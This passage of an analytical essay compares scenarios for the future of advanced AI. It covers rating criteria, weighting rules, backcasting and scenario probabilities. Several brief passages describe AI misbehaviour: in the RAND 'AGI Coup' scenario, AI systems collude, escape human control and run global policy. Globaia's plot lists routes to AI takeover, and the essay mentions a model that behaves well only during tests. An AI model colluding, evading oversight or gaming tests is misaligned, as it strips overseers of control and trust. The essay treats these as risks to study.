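The ratings also assume that each scenario comes about. The team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but doesn't include it in the ratings, so its row of "low" ratings applies to a halt that works.

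### National power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a halt that works badly. In its scenario The Corked Bottle, a serious AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. The US and China both sign the treaty but secretly evade it. Inspections are patchy, each side suspects the other, and the world remains highly unstable.

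Pavel and colleagues, who wrote their study at RAND, sort eight scenarios by who develops AGI and by what happens to national power.

| | The US gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

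One study drew on earlier work and interviews with 26 experts, and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. It concluded that perhaps the most important factor is how centralised AGI development is. If one developer leads, either the US or a rival could gain a great advantage. If many can build AGI, the result could be shared governance, or chaos in which terrorists and other non-state groups become much more powerful. Governments can influence the degree of centralisation, for example through export controls on advanced chips.

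Judging scenarios by national power groups together some very different futures. In The Wild Frontier, AGI spreads to so many companies, states and radicals that governments struggle to cope. In The AGI Coup, AI systems collude, escape human control and direct much of global policy for their own benefit. The US and its adversaries lose power in both, but most people would consider The AGI Coup far worse, because humans in The Wild Frontier can still try to restore order.

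National power is also relative. If AI doubled every country's income, no country would gain power over another. In The New '90s, the US controls the most advanced AGI and decides who benefits from it. The scenario's place in the table doesn't depend on whether the girl in Azerbaijan receives anything.

Some of the interviewed experts took a broader view than the grid. Experts generally disliked a simple choice between the US "winning" and "losing", and many worried about unemployment and inequality even if AGI worked as intended. But national power remains a common criterion in American strategy. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also studies AGI in terms of its effect on competition between the US and China.

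### Human control and human wellbeing

The physicist Max Tegmark takes a much longer view in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes 12 futures that could follow the development of advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line. In "benevolent dictator", for example, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect property rights.

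Tegmark's scenarios fall into three groups, according to Innovation Vista's summary of his book. In some, superintelligence lives alongside humans, either because it wants to or because they force it to. In others, superintelligence never arises because a "gatekeeper" AI blocks it, people deliberately forget the technology, or, as in "egalitarian utopia", they have no reason to build it. In the rest, humanity dies out, with or without AI replacing it.

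Many of these futures are hard to place on a single scale from bad to good. People under the benevolent dictator may be healthy and happy but have no say in how the world is run. Globaia, a group that makes visualisations of global issues, handles this in its interactive page *How It Could Go* by plotting 26 futures on two axes. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans keep, and the vertical axis how well they fare. Readers can add eight routes to an AI takeover to the plot.

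The plot makes it easy to see that a future can combine high wellbeing with little human control, or the reverse. Globaia also makes the stronger claim that "most scenarios involve surrendering control" and that the bad ones cannot be reversed.

As with the UK set, the share of futures with a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans surrender control in 14 of the 26 futures, or 54 percent. Adding the eight takeover routes, all with little human control, would make it 22 of 34, or 65 percent. The danger would seem greater only because someone had described takeover in more detail.

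The position of each dot is also a judgement, and Globaia's explanation of the plot gives no scoring rule. "Human control" could mean that all adults have a vote or that one dictator commands the machines. A high average for wellbeing could hide a miserable minority. Reversibility is not on either axis, so readers can't use the dots to check the claim about it.

### Dominance, thresholds and strict priority

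People who agree on criteria still need a rule for combining them. The least controversial rule is dominance. One future dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the ratings from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the halt dominates all three alternatives, and Threat of Sabotage dominates US National Project. Neither Threat of Sabotage nor US National Project dominates Light-Touch, because Light-Touch has a lower rated risk of war.

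Finding that one option dominates another doesn't require weighting the criteria, but it does depend on which criteria are included. The team lists slow benefits as a drawback of the halt and fast economic benefits as an advantage of Light-Touch, but rates neither. If the team also rated the speed of benefits, the halt would no longer dominate Light-Touch. The halt might still be the better choice, but the team would have to argue that lower risk is worth the delay.

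Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of criteria grows. In the UK set, Augmented Growth dominates Slow Burn on distribution, security and cooperation. Augmented Growth no longer dominates if we add low labour displacement as a fourth criterion, because Slow Burn has less displacement.

Another rule is to set minimum thresholds. An official might reject every scenario with a security score below 4, which removes Open Frontier and Take-Off, and every scenario with a distribution score below 2, which removes Transformation Economy. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth remain. Thresholds suit conditions that people regard as non-negotiable, but they don't distinguish between a scenario that just misses the minimum and one that falls far below it. They can also rule out every scenario, which is unhelpful because one of them will happen anyway.

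Under strict priority, the most important criterion decides the ranking, and the next one is used only to break ties. If security comes first and distribution second, Augmented Growth leads with a 5 on security. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4, and Slow Burn ranks higher of the two because it does better on distribution.

Strict priority works less well when measurements are precise, because lower-ranked criteria only matter in a tie, and exact ties almost never occur. Suppose one future has a 1.00 percent risk of extinction and cures for most diseases, while another has a 0.99 percent risk and cures for none. If avoiding extinction has strict priority, the second future ranks higher, however large the medical benefit of the first.

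A ranking that compares futures on risk first and benefits second can become circular if it ignores small differences in risk. Suppose futures A, B and C carry risks of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 percent, C has the greatest benefits and A the smallest, and the analyst ignores differences of 0.1 percentage points or less. B then beats A and C beats B on benefits, but A beats C on risk.

### Weighted sums and rank reversal

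A weighted sum avoids such circles. The analyst gives each criterion a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The weights express how much of one good thing a person would give up to get more of another. A fairly small change in them can reverse a ranking.

The UK scores for Slow Burn and Open Frontier show this well. Suppose someone cares only about security and about wide distribution of AI, and treats a high score on both as good. Slow Burn has a 3 on distribution and a 4 on security, while Open Frontier has a 5 and a 2. If security has a weight of w, distribution has a weight of 1 − w, and the totals are:

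- Slow Burn: 3(1 − w) + 4w = 3 + w
- Open Frontier: 5(1 − w) + 2w = 5 − 3w

The totals are equal when 3 + w = 5 − 3w, which gives w = 0.5. Open Frontier ranks higher below that weight, and Slow Burn ranks higher above it. Two people could accept every fact in both scenarios and still disagree about which is better if one gives security a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6.

The same weights can be applied to all five scenarios.

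| Scenario | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Open Frontier | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Augmented Growth | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Transformation Economy | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Take-Off | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Augmented Growth overtakes Open Frontier at w = 0.4 and stays ahead at higher values of w. Slow Burn never ranks first, because Augmented Growth scores the same on distribution and higher on security. Take-Off ranks last at all three weights, but it would rank above Transformation Economy if the weight on security were below 0.25.

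The ranking depends on the scores as well as the weights. The UK document gives Slow Burn a 3 on distribution in its narrative but a 2 in its annex. Using the annex score would move the tie with Open Frontier from w = 0.5 to w = 0.6, so the two scores produce different rankings for any weight between those values.

Adding scores also assumes that every step on a scale is worth the same. The Government Office for Science defines its scales by describing their ends, which gives no reason to think the steps are equal. If someone saw no benefit in going from 4 to 5 on distribution, Open Frontier's 5 would be worth only a 4, and the tie would move to about w = 0.33. The steps on the security scale are probably even less equal. A drop from 5 to 4 might mean more fraud, while a drop from 2 to 1 might mean losing control of the world's most powerful AI systems.

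Splitting a criterion can change its weight. The UK security axis covers both loss of control and misuse, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team rates separately. If an analyst made them two criteria and weighted each the same as distribution, security's share of the total weight would rise from half to two-thirds. Slow Burn would then outscore Open Frontier by 3.67 to 3, assuming loss of control and misuse each kept the original security score.

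A weighted sum also lets a large gain in one area make up for a disaster in another. Multiplying the scores makes this harder, because a score near zero lowers the whole result. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers the value of a future as a product of factors. At equal weights, the UK scores for Slow Burn and Open Frontier tie when added, but multiplying them puts Slow Burn ahead, with 3 × 4 = 12 against 5 × 2 = 10. Some writers reduce all criteria to one expected value, but they still have to decide how much each criterion matters.

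### Whose preferences count?

The weight each criterion gets depends on who is judging. Pavel and colleagues chose outcomes that matter to American policymakers. The UK government asks what is best for the UK, although it also asks officials whether people elsewhere would prefer a different future. Preferences could differ over the Transformation Economy scenario, in which two American companies dominate the market and most of the profits leave the UK. A British official would count that against the scenario, but a shareholder in one of those companies would not.

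One approach is to survey the public, as the Future of Life Institute does in its *Superintelligence Survey*. Visitors to the institute's website can choose among Tegmark's 12 scenarios and say what a future civilisation should strive for. But the respondents select themselves, and many probably came because they were interested in his book, which the survey page also advertises. So even a large majority for one scenario would be weak evidence of what most people want.

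Bostrom and colleagues try to be fairly neutral between the values and interests of influential actors, but some of their criteria still favour particular people. One is continuity, which means that wealth and power should not be reshuffled more than necessary. They acknowledge in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor could expect to gain and the rich to lose. They reply that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, not for a few of the poor to change places with the rich. That is a fair reply about random swapping, but someone with very little may still see less value in continuity than someone with a lot.

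### Does the welfare of AI systems count?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team rates four dangers, none of which concerns the welfare of AI systems, and neither axis of Globaia's plot measures it. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, some people argue for AI rights because they think machines are conscious, but none of the six axes covers whether they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues include the treatment of digital minds among their criteria. They use the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong in themselves, for example because they contain sentient minds that suffer. They worry that people could easily overlook mind crime, since a digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress. Digital minds might also be easy to copy, so most of the minds that ever exist could be digital.

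If such minds count equally, their numbers could determine the ranking. Suppose a future has 10 billion humans with a wellbeing of 80 out of 100 and 100 billion digital minds with a wellbeing of 20. The average is 80 if only humans count but about 25 if everyone does. A world that looks like a utopia on Globaia's plot could therefore rank among the worst futures on the list once digital minds are counted.

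Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can suffer, or what would harm them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a system as intelligent as a human might have no interest in avoiding what would be slavery for a person. Counting digital minds equally also causes a political problem, because if they could vote and copy themselves, they could soon outnumber human voters. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let the rich buy influence by paying for copies.

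### Is reversibility valuable in itself?

Many people want a future that later generations can change. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the US to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course the technology takes.

Preferring a reversible future can make sense even if reversibility has no value of its own. Suppose two futures are each worth 60 points, and there is a 50 percent chance that people will later discover a way of living worth 100. The first future lets them switch to it, so its expected worth is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. The second is locked in and stays at 60. The ability to change course is worth 20 points here because people might use it. An analyst who includes those 20 points in the first future's expected worth and then adds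 a separate score for reversibility counts them twice.

The case of a benevolent dictator tests whether reversibility matters for its own sake. Suppose an AI always gives people the society they would choose after careful thought, and nobody will ever have a reason to remove it. The option to remove it would then never be used. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go would see no loss in giving up that option, while someone who still thinks people should have it values reversibility, or perhaps self-government, in itself.

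Reversibility can also be dangerous, because people can undo good arrangements as well as bad ones. If a technology made it cheap and easy to destroy humanity, a ban on it that any country could leave might not last. Bostrom and colleagues accept that preventing such a catastrophe might take a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could keep the ban in place for centuries, but if it turned out to be cruel or mistaken, nobody would have the power to remove it.

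## How is a path to a good outcome specified?

Weights and thresholds can rank only futures that someone has already described, and writers on advanced AI have put much more work into the futures they fear than into the ones they want. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this is because people with very different values agree that extinction or mass suffering would be a disaster but disagree widely about what a flourishing society would look like.

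Avoiding catastrophe is therefore the easiest aim to agree on, but very different scenarios meet it. They include Slow Burn, where little changes; Transformation Economy, where AI displaces a large share of office workers; and, on some views, a world that a benevolent AI dictator runs forever. A government that aimed only to avoid catastrophe would have no reason to prefer one of these to another.

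Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, the page for a 2026 workshop in Seoul, lists some of the benefits that the heads of the largest AI companies hope for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagines a century of biological progress in a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts the end of all disease. *Mapping Positive Visions* accepts these as goals worth fighting for but argues that they leave hard questions unanswered. Abundance can't give everyone the best house on the bay, and somebody would still have to govern. An AI that cured cancer would probably change other things too, because someone would push the technology further.

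### What a usable specification contains

A usable specification starts by describing a state worth reaching, in enough detail that people could tell whether they had reached it. "By 2035, every country can afford a malaria vaccine that AI helped to design" is detailed enough, unlike "AI benefits everyone". The state can be final or a stage from which people expect to do better later.

The writer then needs to identify the conditions for that state, such as factories and clinical trials, and the actors whose help it requires, with a motive for each. The company that owns the AI system may have little reason to work on a vaccine for people who can't pay much, unless richer governments promise to buy the doses. The order of the steps matters too. Governments have to make that promise before the factories are built, because no investor would build them without a buyer. Finally, the writer needs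 to identify where the path could fail. An AI system that is good at designing vaccines might also help someone design a virus, so laboratories that make DNA to order should be screening their customers before the system is widely available.

According to *Mapping Positive Visions*, writers most often leave out the transition to a good outcome. In one popular vision, AI makes the world so rich that a slightly larger share of the wealth isn't worth a war. This might well work once the world is that rich. Before then, a government that expects the leader in AI to control most of the future has a strong reason to grab the lead, and the survey warns of a "last scramble" for position during this period.

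### Backcasting, step by step

Backcasting means working backwards from a chosen end state to the steps that must come before it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in the early 1980s in work on energy policy. Energy forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that expects demand to rise will build power stations, and plentiful power encourages people to use more. In backcasting, analysts instead start with the energy system people want and work out what it would take to get there.

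Robinson later set out the method in six steps. In the invented example below, a country wants independent experts to test every frontier AI model before its release.

1. *Set the purpose and the time frame.* The country wants to keep dangerous models off the market from January 2033.
2. *Turn the purpose into targets and constraints.* Developers there release 40 such models a year. Each test occupies ten people for six months, so the country needs 40 × 10 × 0.5 = 200 full-time testers.
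3. *Describe the present.* The country has 50 qualified testers and no law that obliges anyone to submit a model.
4. *List the outside factors.* These include the number of models per year and whether other countries adopt similar rules.
5. *Build the path, starting from the end.* The country is 150 testers short. Training takes two years, and one course of 50 people can start each January. The last course must start in January 2031, the one before it in 2030 and the first in January 2029, so parliament has to approve the money in 2028.
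6. *Work out the consequences and revise.* A six-month test delays every release, and some developers might move abroad. The country could add an agreement with its neighbours to the path and go through the steps again.

The method is most useful when it shows that a goal is already behind schedule. If developers release 80 models a year, the country needs 400 testers. Training them takes seven courses, the first of which should have started in January 2025. The country would have to run bigger courses, automate part of the testing or accept a later date.

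Backcasting finds the steps a goal requires, but those steps may not be enough to reach it. The country could hire all its testers and still fail to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. A long path can also be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole path has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of success.

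Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a similar method, used at a workshop in Washington in July 2026. There, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures for work and the economy, then worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. They started from two futures that might happen, whereas Robinson's method starts from one that people want, so their results suit a policymaker who has to prepare for a future they can't choose.

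### Working backwards from failure

Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) applies the same technique to disasters. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, asks readers to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He sorts the possible causes into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems add up.

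Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess, and sketches one. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and bars the public from all new models. The best systems are used only for national security and AI research. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and one eventually strikes while it believes it has a temporary lead.

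Only the last step in this story is a catastrophe, and the ban on new models is itself a safety measure. Barak mainly warns that a measure against one failure can contribute to another. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Companies could train AI systems to resist anyone who tries to seize power, but such systems would need the freedom to defy their users, and Barak does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak secrets. Barak would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own so they can watch the government.

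Someone who starts by listing failures will probably notice dangers that an enthusiast for a particular goal would miss. But the result is a list of things to prevent, and a world could avoid all five families of failure and still be disappointing. The list also depends on an idea of what is good. Barak counts rule by a small unelected group as a failure even if everyone is materially well off, but a reader who cared only about living standards would not.

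### Five success stories

AI safety researchers use the term "success story" for a scenario in which their work contributes to a good outcome. Two people who both say that they want safe AI may have very different stories in mind, and research that is vital to one may be useless to the other. Five stories were common by 2019:

- The *Sovereign Singleton* is a superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
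- The *Pivotal Tool* performs one limited but decisive act, such as disabling every unsafe AI project, and then waits for instructions.
- The *Corrigible Contender* has no long-term goals of its own. It does what its users currently want, and competes for resources and influence with other AI systems, some of them perhaps unsafe.
- The *Interim Quality-of-Life Improver* is a fairly weak and safe system that cures diseases and solves technical problems while the great powers hold back anything stronger.
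- The *Research Assistant* helps a leading project to extend its lead, and so prepares the way for one of the other stories.

The ratings below also date from 2019. They are one person's estimates, and other researchers disputed some of them.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
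| Difficulty of making it safe | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human judgement | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Lead needed over rival AI | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can afford to lose capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Needs strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

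Each story involves a trade-off. The Interim Improver is technically easy, but it is the only one that needs strong global coordination. The Corrigible Contender needs no treaty and no head start, but it has to compete with unsafe systems, so any safety measure that makes it slower or weaker could make it lose.

Researchers disagreed most about the rating for human judgement. Some thought that if careful people built the Pivotal Tool and used it once to stop every dangerous project, it would hardly depend on human wisdom afterwards. Others replied that its owners would still have an extremely powerful machine that obeys orders, in a world that their own unilateral act had just destabilised. Every government would want the machine, and its users would face temptation for as long as it existed, whereas the programmers of a Sovereign Singleton face temptation mainly before they switch it on.

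The table compares routes to safe AI but includes almost nothing about life afterwards. Its only description of a good society is the phrase "according to human values".

### Six scenarios and their catalysts

A later set, from 2022, has six sketches of how the arrival of transformative AI could go well. It links them to catalysts, meaning factors that could plausibly make a good transition more likely.

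| Scenario | What goes right | Main catalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | AI systems understand human values and don't seek influence | Fast technical progress |
| Many methods combine | Tests, monitoring and off switches together catch every serious failure | Benchmarks, auditors, red teams, contingency plans |
| Accident and regulation | A disaster leads to strict rules and more safety research | Lobbying, publicity, auditors, red teams |
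| Alignment by chance | The first system happens to follow its operators' intentions | Treaties, domestic laws, safer lines of research |
| US–China cooperation | Both powers restrict advanced AI until it is safe | Treaties, monitoring of computing power, diplomacy |
| Apollo Project | One state gets so far ahead that it can afford caution | Diplomacy, domestic laws, red teams, security clearances |

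Three of the six scenarios include red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The count depends on which scenarios were chosen.

Several of the sketches stop before they establish a good outcome. In the accident scenario, an AI system at a finance company exploits a loophole around 2040 and crashes the stock market. Hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs, and governments impose strict tests on advanced AI. But the crash could just as easily lead to rules for finance, or for how companies *use* AI, while developers keep training stronger models. In the first scenario, alignment is easy, but the sketch doesn't specify who builds the first aligned system, and a dictator could use an obedient AI very effectively.

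Unlike extinction, a good outcome lasts only if people maintain it. Nuclear weapons are an uncomfortable precedent because, although treaties, norms and fear have prevented a nuclear war so far, people still have to work to prevent one.

Strategists use the term "theory of victory" for an explanation of why a set of actions should lead to success. Unlike a success story, it has to include the causal claim, which people can then challenge. The theory for the Apollo Project might be that if one state has a large enough lead, its rivals will see that they can't win and will stop their own projects in return for a share of the benefits, and the leader can then use its lead to work on safety. This fails if rivals can't tell how far behind they are, if they would rather sabotage the leader than join it, or if the leader uses its advantage for something else. A government could look for evidence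 on all three points before spending anything.

### Tool AI and d/acc

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two much fuller scenarios under the name AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts in AI, biology, economics and other fields. Each scenario describes a plausible future by 2035, with a timeline, enabling conditions and tensions. The institute offered them for criticism, not as predictions. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones in each scenario, so that readers could later check whether the world was on either path.

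The Tool AI pathway relies on powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act alone. Its central claim is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. For example, a tool might propose a thousand drug candidates and predict their side effects, while scientists decide which to test. The main enabler is coordination to limit AI agents, since a company that kept people in charge could otherwise lose business to one that didn't. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute and one of the experts behind the pathway, has since said in the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* that this might involve legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

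Tools can still take over much paid work, and poverty persists in the scenario. As one remedy, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. People would then have an income and some influence even if their labour were worth little.

The second pathway, d/acc, spreads control instead of limiting autonomy. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The idea is that people should speed up technology, especially the kinds that make it easier to defend than to attack, and that no single authority should control it. Examples of defensive technologies include vaccines, secure software and early detection of new viruses.

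Much of the d/acc scenario describes everyday life. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries, earn money by trading power with the grid, and can disconnect from it at once when it fails. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, prediction markets and business, so they depend less on any one institution. Profit is the main thing that makes these changes possible. Distributed energy spreads because it becomes cheaper and there are new ways to earn income from it, and the projects that succeed sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it.

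The scenario itself describes a serious tension, "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones remain exposed when the grid goes down. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted some of the economics, because batteries are still far too expensive to store days' worth of power and farming under artificial light is inefficient. These details could be wrong without much effect on the main idea, since a d/acc world could buy its backup power from another source.

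*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the more damaging objection that strong AI in a decentralised world eventually reaches many people, including terrorists, so defence has to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic. Excellent protection against hacking would not prevent a catastrophe if one group could release a biological virus that nobody could stop. The Technical Governance Team calls this "a very strong requirement" and doubts that defensive technology can meet it, though it expects defence to prevent some harms. Barak is more hopeful about software, where AI can find and fix flaws cheaply, but is less sure about biological weapons.

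The Tool AI pathway gives up whatever only autonomous systems could achieve, probably including some speed. It also needs an authority to enforce the limit on agents, and that authority could itself become too powerful. The d/acc pathway avoids such an authority, but then nobody could order a halt, since nobody controls everyone's AI. The Tool AI world would be much better placed if AI systems turned out to be hard to align, while d/acc would look better if the main danger were a government that used AI against its own citizens.

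The Tool AI and d/acc pathways can also be combined, as Erkers discusses in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Tools for designing vaccines or checking software fit both pathways. Combining them is harder where Tool AI requires a rule that applies to everyone, because d/acc has no one to enforce it.

Nearly every expert interviewed for AI Pathways preferred Tool AI, "at least for the near term". The same reader pointed out that only one of 39 voters in an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had chosen to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, and that people could still build AGI later, once society had absorbed the tools and prepared for something stronger.

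### Utopia or viatopia?

Some visions describe a destination in detail. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives the example of Stratified Utopia, which divides the cosmos among people with different kinds of values. People who care about family, parties and sacred places mostly want things on or near Earth, while people who want as much happiness as possible in the universe can use distant galaxies just as well. If the first group gets the inner shell of space and the second gets the outer shells, each might get about 99 percent of what it wants. Neither has to defeat the other, as long as their values stay different and neither takes over the process that allocates the shells.

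Other visions specify a process and leave its results open. In a liberal pluralist future, for example, groups may live as they like as long as they don't dominate others, and anyone has the right to leave their group. Protecting that right requires an enforcer strong enough to restrain even a superintelligence, and nobody could leave the enforcer's territory.

William MacAskill's "viatopia" is a third kind of target, an intermediate state from which people are on track for a near-best future even though they haven't yet decided what that future is. A world in viatopia would have a very low risk of catastrophe, many options still open and good conditions for debate. MacAskill argues for humility about ideals, because much of what seemed obviously right a century ago now seems monstrous, and old utopias often read like dystopias. A generation that made its own ideal permanent would probably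 lock in some terrible mistakes. People who disagree about almost everything else could also support viatopia, because each group can hope to win the argument later.

Waiting safely may itself require decisions that people can't reverse. To bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, they might have to set up a global authority, settle who may colonise space and choose which AI systems to build. These are some of the questions they were supposed to think about first. Somebody also has to decide when the thinking is over, and the institutions that keep options open could become permanent. Delay has other drawbacks, especially if human influence over AI is shrinking in the meantime.

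Competition is a further threat, and it dominated part of a July 2025 workshop on the world after AGI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good societies could compete with "locusts", groups that use all their resources to multiply as fast as possible. A civilisation that pauses to reflect on its values seems likely to lose to them. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research centre, replied with a model of two rival states in which citizens' welfare can survive. This result is encouraging for a world of two superpowers, but it doesn't show what would happen with many more.

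In the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, David Duvenaud, the Toronto computer scientist who convened the workshop, writes that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI. He adds that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

None of this favours a detailed utopia over viatopia, because Stratified Utopia would also have to survive the locusts and would need agreement on the final allocation as well. Viatopia requires less, but its supporters still need to explain which decisions can wait. Decisions about dividing distant galaxies probably can, but those about control over the first superintelligence can't. *Mapping Positive Visions* recommends faster work on tools that help people reason, forecast and negotiate, since nearly every vision it covers would need them.

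### Whose good outcome?

Any picture of a good future reflects the values of the people who wrote it. The experts behind AI Pathways include many technologists, which may explain why their good futures contain so much technology, including prediction markets. People from other backgrounds might have left those markets out.

One response is to avoid positive visions and concentrate on preventing extinction, which nearly everyone opposes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that this only looks neutral, because it directs attention to imagined catastrophes with huge hypothetical numbers and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. Putting extinction first also lets decision-makers avoid democratic questions about who gains and who loses. People who worry about extinction can fairly answer that a danger may be real even though nobody has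 seen it yet, but they are still choosing which risks to prioritize.

A written vision at least gives critics something to object to, and some of their objections will turn out to be about facts. According to *Mapping Positive Visions*, which vision people prefer depends heavily on which threats they expect and whether they think attack or defence will have the advantage. Someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics will accept more concentrated power than someone who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship, even if both want the same kind of society. Evidence about pandemics could narrow their disagreement.

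Other disagreements would remain however much evidence people had, and handing them to a machine would still leave people with choices to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act only where those wishes agree. The programmers would still have to choose the AI's starting point, including whether to count the wishes of animals and digital minds.

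## Where do the probabilities attached to scenarios come from?

A government may know every step on a path to a good outcome and still not know whether the path has a 2 percent or a 50 percent chance of working. Some scenario writers estimate such probabilities, as the AI Futures Project does for the rival plans in *Plan A*, while others refuse to on principle.

The Government Office for Science refuses to attach probabilities to its scenarios because it sees the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the full list of possibilities. It thinks more data and calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty.

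A second complaint is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that such figures, which people in the industry call "p(doom)", sound scientific but have no data behind them. (Shendruk then restated the figure as a chance by 2030, although a decade from 2026 ends in 2036. Dates get lost easily.)

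Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defends giving rough probabilities. He thinks readers should hold them "very lightly", but he prefers them to phrases like "significant risk", which could mean 1 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. He also points out that people act on assumptions about the future whether or not they make forecasts. For example, a ministry that spends nothing on emergency shutdown powers is acting as if it will probably never need them.

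Shendruk is right that putting a number on a belief adds no evidence. It only makes the belief precise enough for others to dispute, which requires explaining clearly what the number refers to.

### Outcomes that add up to 100 percent

The probabilities of the five UK scenarios can add up to more than 100 percent. According to the Government Office for Science, the real future will include elements of each scenario and could move from one into another. Someone could consistently estimate that, at some point before 2030, the world has a 60 percent chance of resembling Slow Burn, a 50 percent chance of resembling Open Frontier and a 30 percent chance of resembling Augmented Growth. These can add up to 140 percent because the world could resemble all three in turn.

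Probabilities must add up to 100 percent only when the outcomes form a partition, meaning that every possible future belongs to exactly one of them. A partition also needs a date and a rule for borderline cases.

One easy way to build a partition is to ask yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and stop at the first yes. The numbers here are invented, and the date is 2050:

1. Has there been an existential catastrophe? (10 percent)
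2. If not, has AI left most people worse off than in 2026? (20 percent of the remaining 90, or 18 percent)
3. If not, has AI made most people's lives much better? (half of the remaining 72, or 36 percent)
4. Everything else, including worlds where AI changed little. (the last 36 percent)

A full scenario is far more specific than any of these outcomes. Each added detail can only lower its probability, even if it makes the story more convincing. Forecasts of single events, such as those for the milestones in the Foresight Institute's scenarios, can put an upper limit on a scenario's probability. If a scenario requires a milestone that has a 30 percent chance, the scenario can't be more than 30 percent likely.

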